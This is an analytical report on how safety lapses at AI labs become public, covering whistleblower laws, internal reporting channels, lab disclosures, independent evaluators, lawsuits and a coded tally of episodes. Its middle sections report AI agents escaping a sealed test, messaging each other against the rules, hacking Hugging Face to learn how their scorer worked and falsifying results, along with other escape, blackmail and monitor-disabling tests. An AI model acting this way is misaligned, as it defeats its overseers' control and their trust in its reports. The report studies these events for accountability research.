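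AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggested that many did not know about or understand their companies' reporting systems. One insider said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". People who agree to speak to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually distrustful of their employers, so it is hard to know how common this is. A larger survey could help, and AIWI has been running an anonymous one for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It was still open in June 2026, and AIWI does not appear to have published the results. AIWI says it will not use the results to rank companies, so readers may learn more about the industry than about any particular lab.

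### What California protects

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main whistleblower section (reproduced by FindLaw) bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

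SB 53's protection for reporting a danger covers only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this might include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still report violations of the law, including SB 53 itself, but contractors and external evaluators generally have no protection.

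A catastrophic risk must also threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only some causes count, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon, escaping human control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not count.

In May 2024, OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a week. If it did the same today, an employee who reasonably believed this broke the company's published safety framework could tell the attorney general under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If she thought the schedule was careless but allowed by the framework, she would need reasonable cause to believe there was a specific danger of catastrophe. That would be hard to show, since even the staff who complained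 in 2024 had expected GPT-4o to pass. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect her in either case if she tells the Washington Post.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. They must send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Every quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. OpenAI did not promise monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors in its January policy, although AIWI noted that it might provide them in practice.

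The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, and the court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten her colleagues.

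### Illinois, Washington and Europe

Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Like California's law, it protects covered employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act to the authorities, and it requires an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that these duties begin on 1 January 2027, a year before the law's requirements for audits and large developers' safety frameworks. Individuals cannot sue under the act, according to a summary of the bill on BillTrack50. But the bill also amends Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation, which may give employees another way to bring a claim.

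No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support, but Congress had not passed it as of January 2026, according to AIWI. Transformer wrote that new federal protections were unlikely in the short term because the Trump administration was more interested in stopping states from regulating AI. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did, however, openly support SB 53.

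The European Union's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive is broader. It protects people who report breaches of EU law, including contractors, job applicants and suppliers, as well as those who help them report. Unlike SB 53, it can also protect disclosures to the press. According to OpenAI's summary in an appendix for its European staff, a person may go public if an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. In November 2025, the EU also launched a secure tool for reporting breaches of its AI Act.

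An OpenAI employee in Dublin who found a dangerous breach of EU law might therefore be free to tell a newspaper, while a colleague in San Francisco who found the same problem would have to choose between an official channel and an unprotected leak. But the directive covers only breaches of law, so it would not protect the Dublin employee if she merely thought the company was moving too fast.

### Whether anyone has used the protections

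As of December 2026, no AI lab employee seems to have publicly invoked SB 53's whistleblower protections. This is weak evidence about how often employees use them, because they could report to the attorney general or through an anonymous channel without the public finding out.

*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported on OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three employees in October 2026. If the three sued under SB 53, they would first have to show that they had made a protected report. Talking to METR would probably not qualify, because METR is neither a government authority nor a manager at OpenAI. A complaint to their own managers might qualify if it concerned a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. To meet its burden of proof, OpenAI might then have to show how it had treated other employees who broke its rules.

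### Effects on what the public hears

Good internal channels probably reduce leaks, because a lab that fixes a problem gives its staff less reason to call a journalist. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports faced fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and those they did face were smaller. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules, so the study does not show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. But it suggests that a large number of internal complaints is not a bad sign.

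Legal protection makes it safer to report concerns outside the company and should lead to more disclosures. Rewards may have a stronger effect. In *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton expects US Justice Department rewards to make employees more likely to report misconduct without telling their company first, because the department pays only for information it doesn't already have. Those rewards come from money forfeited in criminal cases, so they would seldom apply to reports of a skipped safety test.

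More disclosures to officials could mean fewer news stories, leaving the public less informed about the labs. An employee who can safely tell the attorney general may do that instead of leaking, and the attorney general may keep the report confidential.

A lab with few leaks could therefore have an excellent internal channel or a frightened staff. Suppose 20 employees at one lab each raise a serious concern internally in a year. The lab resolves 15 of the concerns, and one of the five unsatisfied employees goes to the press. At another lab, 20 employees have equally serious concerns but distrust the internal channel, so 19 say nothing and one goes to the press. Newspapers would report one leak from each lab. If both labs published the figures that AIWI has asked for, the first could report 15 resolved concerns, while the second would have none to report.

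## Evidence that does not depend on dissenting insiders

The public can learn a lot about how careful a lab is even if its staff never complain publicly. The lab may report its own failures, let outside evaluators examine it, hand over documents in a lawsuit, or release a product that misbehaves in front of users. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the public learned a lot about the incident without a leak or a protest by staff.

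### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had got into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were or which model powered them, and it had already told law enforcement. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability.

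OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the intervening dates. The main attack on Hugging Face ran from 10 to 13 July. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems, where agents were still gaining access. OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July. It does not seem to have suspected its own models before the alert. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

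One day from discovery to disclosure is fast, but keeping quiet would have been very risky for OpenAI, because Hugging Face was already investigating with outside specialists and might have traced the attack. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI does when nobody outside the company knows that anything has gone wrong.

OpenAI's agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages on 12 May and had reached the internet, against the rules, by 26 May. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed some of the weaknesses and restarted the tests. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that incident did not know about the messages between agents or understand how much they mattered.

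The public learned of the May events only on 5 August, when two OpenAI employees described them at the Black Hat security conference (Fortune, 2026). Companies do not normally announce every internal outage, and OpenAI says it did not yet understand what it had seen. Still, agents that reach the internet from a test meant to be sealed have bypassed a precaution. If the agents had not attacked another company, outsiders might not have found out.

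OpenAI's story also changed as it learned more. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. A week later it added seven bullet points. One disclosed that the models had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared this update unfavourably with the 23 pages Hugging Face had just published.

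A 37-page technical report followed on 26 August. In it, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Forlini noted that the report left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents and contained less raw evidence than Hugging Face's.

OpenAI's admissions are strong evidence that its containment and monitoring failed. Few companies would falsely admit to failing for a week to notice their own models attacking somebody else, even if they wanted to exaggerate how capable those models are. The first post did say that the incident involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", but Hugging Face's records independently confirm the attack. The admissions are weaker evidence about why OpenAI missed the signs in May, because only OpenAI has the relevant records.

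### What else labs disclose

Anthropic announced its own models' break-outs within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, so the two disclosures may not be independent signs of candour. After a competitor discloses such incidents, a lab has good reason to search its own records and will probably be criticised less for what it finds.

Anthropic had published an earlier example that no outside company had noticed, so it could probably have kept the incident to itself. Its April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview described a test in which researchers asked an early version of the model to try to escape a sealed environment and contact one of them. The model did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its success on several obscure public websites.

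This result and the blackmail test that Anthropic published in 2025 both concern a model's behaviour, which labs seem readier to report than their own decisions. Publishing an alarming test result reflects well on a lab because it shows that the lab ran the test, while admitting that it skipped a test earns it no such credit. Readers of the labs' safety reports may therefore learn much more about what the models do wrong than about what the companies do wrong.

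Share offerings put more pressure on a company to be frank. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a document describing the material risks to its business, and investors can sue if the document is misleading. The SEC can also penalise a company for presenting something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had done this. For more than two years it had warned investors that somebody might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that a developer had.

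AI labs are starting to prepare share offerings, and the Facebook case suggests checking whether their risk statements say a harm "could" happen or "has" happened. A warning that a company's models could behave in unexpected ways is true of every lab. A statement that the models have already caused a particular kind of harm would be much more informative, because the company's lawyers would be unlikely to allow it unless it were true.

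Unlike a safety report, these documents are meant to protect investors, so a company must disclose what could affect the value of its shares. It would probably have to disclose a breach that led to lawsuits, but probably not a rushed safety test of a model that turned out to be harmless, even if rushing the test broke a promise to the public.

### What evaluators found at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's own. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents realised that the attack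 was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway, mostly because they thought it would help the group to cheat.

The report corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the motive. According to OpenAI's July post, the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. The evaluators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of making contact with each other. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. This account is more worrying because the agents were trying to deceive the system that graded them.

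It also supplied some of what Forlini had found missing. The evaluators did not print the full instructions, but they reported that OpenAI had told the agents to solve each task in one specified way and warned them that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this restriction at length, so OpenAI had not just forgotten to tell them what was allowed.

OpenAI controlled much of the investigation's scope. It chose the dates covered and agreed with the evaluators on seven questions, one of which it had added. The agreement excluded the events of May, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how OpenAI had run its own investigation and whether its planned fixes would be enough. These topics matter most for judging whether OpenAI was careless. Greenblatt (2026) pointed out in a shorter post, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the evaluators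 also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims.

Within those limits they had unusually good access. OpenAI first planned to have them on its premises for two days, but invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They talked in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They were allowed to describe the terms of the work, and stated that apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. One marked redaction covers how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

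An evaluator who relies on the company for data can sometimes check whether it is complete. Here, the evaluators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in their files for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their files wrote well over 95% of the messages. If OpenAI had withheld the agents that wrote a fifth of the messages, about 20 of the 100 would have had no author in the files. But the messages also came from OpenAI, so this check could not detect a conversation missing from both the messages and the files.

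The evaluators were frank about other weaknesses:

- They could not run the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, so they could not test how it behaved under different conditions.
- At least 96 of the records contained results that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples they found were small and obvious, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot.
- There was far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

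The evaluators had the model they were investigating summarise the evidence, which nobody would ask of a suspect in a human investigation. They did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them. They estimated that the analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. They took no payment for the work.

According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), METR returned to one of the excluded subjects in October and reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this.

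None of this evidence required an employee to dissent, but evaluators still need staff who will answer their questions. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact, may have made other staff more reluctant to answer.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Later in 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators work inside their companies for longer periods. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to employees'. The company reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but could show the material to outsiders who would publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess.

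METR has six people at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). In November OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

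METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November that show how these rights work in practice. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic explained that the material could have helped other developers move faster.

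That is a legitimate reason, and people who worry about a race between labs should want such information to stay private. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one, so they have to trust METR, much as readers of an anonymous leak have to trust the reporter. METR has the advantage that it is named, saw the evidence over a longer period, and was free to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and how much METR's findings depended on it.

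In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI would automate AI research. In the second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider without access could hardly have made this criticism. METR also had good reason to stay on good terms with a company that was letting it work in its offices, so its disagreement is more credible than praise would have been.

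The disagreement is far from proof that Anthropic broke a promise, since "plausible" means the company could still be right. The disagreement would matter more if Anthropic had delayed a precaution because it thought the threshold had not yet been reached.

Labs can also decline to take part in outside evaluations. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot exercise that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the danger that AI agents used inside the companies might go out of control. A lab that stays out of such exercises gives evaluators much less to criticise, and its absence is at most weak evidence that it has something to hide.

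### Musk v. Altman and the removal of Sam Altman

Evaluators mostly study models and safeguards. They seldom see arguments between executives, which can matter just as much for safety. The most famous came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board gave no examples, and although Altman was back within five days, outsiders spent months guessing whether a safety problem had led to his removal.

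OpenAI explained the removal in March 2024, after a law firm had reviewed the events. According to the company's summary, the board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI did not publish the full review. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed him, said in a podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes on several occasions. These accounts can both be true, since the directors may have cared less about the risk from any one product than about whether they could believe what Altman told them about safety.

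Musk's lawsuit made it possible to check some earlier insider accounts. In March 2024 the New York Times had reported that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had both raised concerns about Altman with the board. Sutskever's lawyer denied that he had approached the board. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the directors a memo because they asked him for it. The leak was right in substance. The lawyer's denial may have been literally accurate if the directors approached Sutskever, but it would have misled most readers.

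Sutskever also testified that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati and that he had relied heavily on secondhand knowledge, which changes how much the other accounts are worth as evidence. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, reports that Altman told Murati the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go before the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, the lawyer was confused about where Altman had got that impression. If the story is accurate, it is one of the few specific claims connecting the board crisis to a safety decision.

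The testimony suggests that the book, Sutskever's memo and the directors' decision may all depend largely on what Murati saw and saved, so they may not be three separate reasons to doubt Altman's honesty. She was well placed to know, and screenshots are better evidence than memories. But she is one witness, and Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers rather than lied about them.

Court evidence is less independent of insiders than it looks, because much of it consists of their own words. But a lawsuit can force reluctant people to testify under oath, answer the other side's questions and hand over emails. The evidence therefore doesn't depend on anyone deciding that the public interest outweighs their career.

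The evidence a lawsuit uncovers also depends on who is suing and why. Musk argued that OpenAI had abandoned its mission as a nonprofit, so his lawyers had more reason to look for broken promises about money and control than for skipped safety tests. He also owned a competing lab. Some evidence about safety came out because it bore on the mission, including Rosie Campbell's testimony about OpenAI closing its safety teams. But nobody was systematically investigating OpenAI's precautions.

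No case has revealed as much about the leadership of Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Authors sued Anthropic over copyright, and a judge found in 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, but the court had no reason to examine how Anthropic tests its models. Safety lapses rarely give anyone grounds to sue unless they injure someone, so courts are likely to uncover them only by accident or after they have done damage.

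### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok

Anyone can check what a lab has released and when. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025. In mid-April it published a short model card, a document that summarises a model's abilities and safety tests. Google said it had waited because it considered the release experimental. People were already using the model before the card appeared, so this mainly shows that Google had set its threshold for publishing a card at a point that suited it. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking an international safety commitment.

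The dates show that the card was late, but they don't show that the testing was late. According to a later technical report, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early warning level for its ability to help with cyberattacks, though not the danger threshold. Outsiders would have wanted to know about such a result in March, and they could not find out whether Google knew it then.

Three incidents at xAI in 2025 revealed more about how a company worked, because they concerned the written instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. The company again blamed an unauthorised change.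 It promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In July Grok praised Hitler. Because xAI was now publishing Grok's instructions, outsiders could see that it had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed that line and later apologised. It attributed the behaviour to a code change, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok too ready to echo users' extremist posts.

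The first incident could have been one employee's mistake. By May, xAI had evidence that a single person could change what its chatbot told millions of people, and had apparently not fixed the problem. That apparent failure is better evidence of carelessness than the offensive answers, because requiring a second person to approve a change takes little effort and is well understood. The July incident is harder to interpret, because either nobody reviewed the change properly or somebody reviewed it and did not foresee the result. Because xAI had promised to publish its instructions to Grok, outsiders could see what they said but not who had approved them.

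Even attentive users can only examine what a lab releases. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. It had no model card, and nobody outside the company could have tried it.

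## A count of known episodes by first source

Nobody seems to have published a count of how episodes at AI labs first became public. Several tallies come close, but none shows what share of episodes insiders were the first to reveal.

### Existing tallies

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 16 AI safety stories from March 2025 to February 2026 that it attributes to anonymous insiders. Seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. None concerns Google. At least three relied largely on people outside the labs, such as a former Pentagon official who described xAI's defence contract. The bigger problem is that AIWI set out to collect insider stories, so its list doesn't provide a comparison group of stories from other sources.

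*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), by contrast, excludes incidents known only from press coverage, which rules out almost any leak. It codes 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules, grouped into 16 entries. Eleven entries rest mainly or entirely on a developer's own account, and none rests on a leak.

The largest tally is in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the SEC. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%) in those filings. This figure measures what companies tell investors, so it could miss an incident that a company announced on its website but not in a filing. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

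### Two lists and the rules for coding them

The count below is this report's own. It is small and only illustrative, and another person would probably code some episodes differently.

The index list contains the 16 events that the Future of Life Institute recorded under "Major Safety Incidents & Response" in its summer 2026 index. The list's advantage is that one team searched for incidents at all nine companies. The count treats related lawsuits over the Character.AI chatbot as one event but separates the other lawsuits and crimes that the institute grouped together.

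The wider list contains 39 episodes from the earlier sections. Those sections are mostly about insiders, so the list certainly overrepresents insider episodes. It leaves out matters with little bearing on AI safety, such as Anthropic's memo on Gulf investment. It also leaves out published test results, such as Claude's blackmail, because they describe a model rather than the lab's conduct. Follow-ups count as part of the original episode, so the SEC complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements is not counted separately.

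The first source is whoever first let the public learn what the lab had done, or what the critic thought of it. Later confirmation doesn't change the coding. Three cases show how this works:

- In February 2026 a teenager killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The killings were public at once, but the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI staff had been alarmed by the killer's chats months earlier and that the company had not called the police. Fox News relayed the story, which the Journal attributed to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI then confirmed that it had known about the account. This counts as an insider episode.
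- Hugging Face announced the July 2026 break-in first, but OpenAI revealed whose agents were responsible, so OpenAI is the first source.
- In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of one product and the existence of an unreleased model. OECD's *Anthropic Faces Security Scrutiny After Claude Code and Mythos AI Leaks* (2026) calls these leaks. They are on neither list, but would not count as insider episodes, because no employee chose to reveal anything.

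Each episode is listed under the year it became public and coded as an alleged lapse (L), an opinion (O) or a grievance (G). A resignation over company policy counts as an opinion. All 16 events on the index list count as alleged lapses, although a company attacked by criminals may have done nothing wrong.

This is the wider list in full:

| Company | Insiders were the first source | Someone else was the first source |
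|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exit agreements (2024, G); GPT-4 in Bing (2024, L); *A Right to Warn* (2024, O); Leike's resignation (2024, O); promised computing power (2024, L); GPT-4o testing (2024, L); the 2023 intrusion (2024, L); Aschenbrenner's dismissal (2024, G); Kokotajlo's count of departures (2024, O); shorter safety tests (2025, L); GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board (2025, L); Beiermeister's dismissal (2026, G); Hitzig's resignation (2026, O); Astra's technique (2026, L); Robinson's resignation (2026, O); the three safety dismissals (2026, G) | Altman's removal (2023, O); flattering ChatGPT update (2025, L); weaker pledge to pause (2025, L); Hugging Face break-in (2026, L); gaps in monitoring (2026, L) |
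| Anthropic | Secret non-disparagement clauses (2024, G); Sharma's resignation (2026, O); Coxon's resignation (2026, O) | Break-outs (2026, L); weaker pledge to pause (2026, L); METR's doubts about a warning threshold (2026, L) |
| Google DeepMind | Turner's resignation (2026, O); Liguori's resignation (2026, O) | Late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card (2025, L); weaker pledge to pause (2025, L) |
| Meta | Chatbot rules (2025, L) | Weaker pledge to pause (2026, L) |
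| xAI | Project Skippy (2025, G) | Grok told to ignore sources critical of Musk (2025, L); "white genocide" replies (2025, L); praise of Hitler (2025, L); sexualised images (2026, L) |
| Several labs | *Pacing the Frontier* (2026, O) | |

### The totals

Each cell gives the number of episodes that began with insiders, out of all the episodes coded.

| Company | Index list | Wider list | Wider list, lapses only |
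|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 of 5 | 16 of 21 | 7 of 11 |
| Anthropic | 0 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Meta | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| xAI | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai | 0 of 5 | none listed | none listed |
| Several labs | none listed | 1 of 1 | none listed |
| **Total** | **1 of 16 (6%)** | **24 of 39 (62%)** | **8 of 22 (36%)** |

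Insiders were the first source for 62% of the episodes on the wider list but only 36% of the lapses. They were the first source for all six grievances and ten of the eleven opinions, as expected, since employees are the people who resign from labs and get fired by them. The 36% figure is therefore much more relevant to whether labs skip precautions.

Seven of the eight lapses that insiders revealed were at OpenAI. Of the eleven lapses at other companies, insiders were the first source for only one, Meta's chatbot rules. Without insiders, the public would know much less about OpenAI's lapses but nearly as much about the listed lapses at xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

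The figures for single companies are fragile because most rest on a handful of episodes. The wider list seems to understate how much xAI's insiders have revealed. It omits two stories that are on AIWI's list, one in Business Insider in which more than 30 current and former xAI workers described users' requests for child sexual abuse material, and one in the Washington Post about warnings from xAI's safety staff.

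### Why the lists differ

The index list covers incidents involving a company's AI products that caused serious harm or could have. Such harm usually has a victim, and victims or their families can sue. Five of the 16 events became public through lawsuits, including claims that chatbots had encouraged suicide. Police, prosecutors or regulators revealed three more, and companies announced another three. The other five each had a different source: a security firm, hackers who had stolen code, Grok's public behaviour, sources familiar with a US military system and, for Tumbler Ridge, insiders at OpenAI.

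A rushed safety test of a harmless model would be very unlikely to appear on the index list, because it injures nobody and customers can't tell how much time the testers had.

The wider list of 22 lapses can be used to check this explanation. Ten were visible from outside because they involved a product's behaviour or a published document, and insiders were not the first source for any of them. Of the 12 that took place inside a company, insiders revealed eight and labs or external evaluators revealed four.

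The difference therefore depends partly on whether a lab made its promise in public and whether outsiders can check it. The Future of Life Institute compared successive versions of Google DeepMind's safety framework, all of which are public. In the original, the company said it "would" put development on hold in certain circumstances. In the next version, it said its response "may involve" doing so, and later versions contained no such commitment. OpenAI's promise of computing power was also public, but its allocation of chips was not, so outsiders had to rely on insiders to learn whether it had kept the promise.

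Allmendinger and colleagues found a related pattern in financial filings. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or was attacked, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers suggest that a harm is more likely to appear in a filing when somebody can make the company pay for it. That would also help explain why lawsuits reveal much more about chatbots than about skipped tests.

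### 2024 and 2026

In the wider list, insiders were the first source for all ten episodes from 2024 and for ten of the 17 from 2026. The same comparison is not possible with the index list, which contains only one event from 2024.

The change is much larger for lapses. Insiders revealed all four in 2024 but only one of eight in 2026, the monitoring problem with Astra. The other seven came to light through labs, evaluators, published documents and public product behaviour, while insiders mostly supplied opinions and grievances. All four hidden lapses that labs or evaluators revealed date from 2026: the break-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic and the problems METR found at each company.

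This might mean that the public now depends less on insiders, but eight lapses are thin evidence, and two of them came to light after OpenAI's agents attacked a company that was bound to notice. Disclosure may also be getting riskier for labs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI it may have broken the law when its systems hacked other companies. Their letter might make a lab less willing to announce its next break-out. The presence of evaluators inside the labs is a better reason to expect the change to last, as long as the labs keep letting them in.

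The figure of ten out of ten for 2024 is also partly due to the coding rules, which exclude test results. Labs published worrying information that year, including the test in which OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring. Adding the o1 result would make the figure ten out of eleven.

### Recoding the doubtful cases

Newspapers often describe a source only as familiar with the matter, which could mean an employee, a director, an investor or an outside tester. It is also hard to tell who first revealed the shortage of computing power. Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI labs, noted at the time that a team member had complained to TechCrunch before Fortune's story. But Leike and the newspapers' sources were apparently all insiders, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the count in this case.

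On the wider list, seven of the insider episodes might have begun with someone other than an insider. These are the three OpenAI dismissals and the entries on the shorter safety tests, GPT-4 Turbo, Astra and Anthropic's secret clauses. Conversely, Altman's removal could count as an insider episode because Sutskever was both an employee and a director. Grok's sexualised images could too, because xAI workers had described similar problems months before the public scandal.

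On the index list, Tumbler Ridge is the only insider episode, and the Journal's sources may not have worked at OpenAI. Three other events could move the opposite way:

- Grok's sexualised images are on this list as well.
- The institute's entry on Meta's chatbots and children relies on court filings from January 2026, but a leak had exposed part of the problem the previous August.
- Claude may have helped the US military to target a school in Minab, Iran. The News, carrying a Washington Post story, attributed details of Claude's part in the wider campaign to three people familiar with the military's system. Nothing suggests that they worked for Anthropic, but they might have.

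The next table shows the share that began with insiders if every doubtful case on a list moves the same way.

| | Lowest | As coded | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index list | 0% | 6% | 25% |
| Wider list | 44% | 62% | 67% |
| Wider list, lapses only | 23% | 36% | 41% |

Across all episodes, the wider list depends more on insiders than the index list does under any of these codings. For lapses alone, the two lists' ranges overlap slightly, so the difference could disappear if nearly every doubtful case had been coded wrongly. That is unlikely, because the doubts are mostly unrelated and the errors would have to run in opposite directions on the two lists.

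The choice of episodes affects the overall share about as much as the coding does. Seven stories that appear to come from lab insiders are on AIWI's list but not on the wider list. They include the two about xAI and a report that OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT to help find leakers. Adding all seven would raise the overall share from 62% to 67%. Adding three published test results instead (o1, Claude's blackmail and the Mythos escape) would lower it to 57%.

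## Inferring actual lapses from reported ones

A count of known episodes leaves out every lapse that stayed secret. To get from known episodes to actual lapses, one has to allow for the exposure probability, or how likely a lapse is to come out. On average:

known episodes = actual lapses × exposure probability

Suppose Lab A commits 10 lapses in a year and half of them come out, so the public hears of five. Lab B commits 20, but only one in ten comes out, so the public hears of two. Lab B would look more careful from the public record, even though it committed twice as many lapses.

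### How far exposure can distort a comparison

Someone who knew both labs' exposure probabilities could recover the number of actual lapses by dividing each lab's known episodes by its probability. Five divided by 0.5 gives Lab A's 10 lapses, and two divided by 0.1 gives Lab B's 20. Outsiders rarely know either probability, but they can work out how different the two would have to be to reverse the ranking. Lab A has committed more lapses if 5 divided by its exposure probability is greater than 2 divided by Lab B's, which is true whenever Lab A's probability is less than 2.5 times Lab B's. In the example it is five times Lab B's, so ranking the labs by known episodes gets the order wrong.

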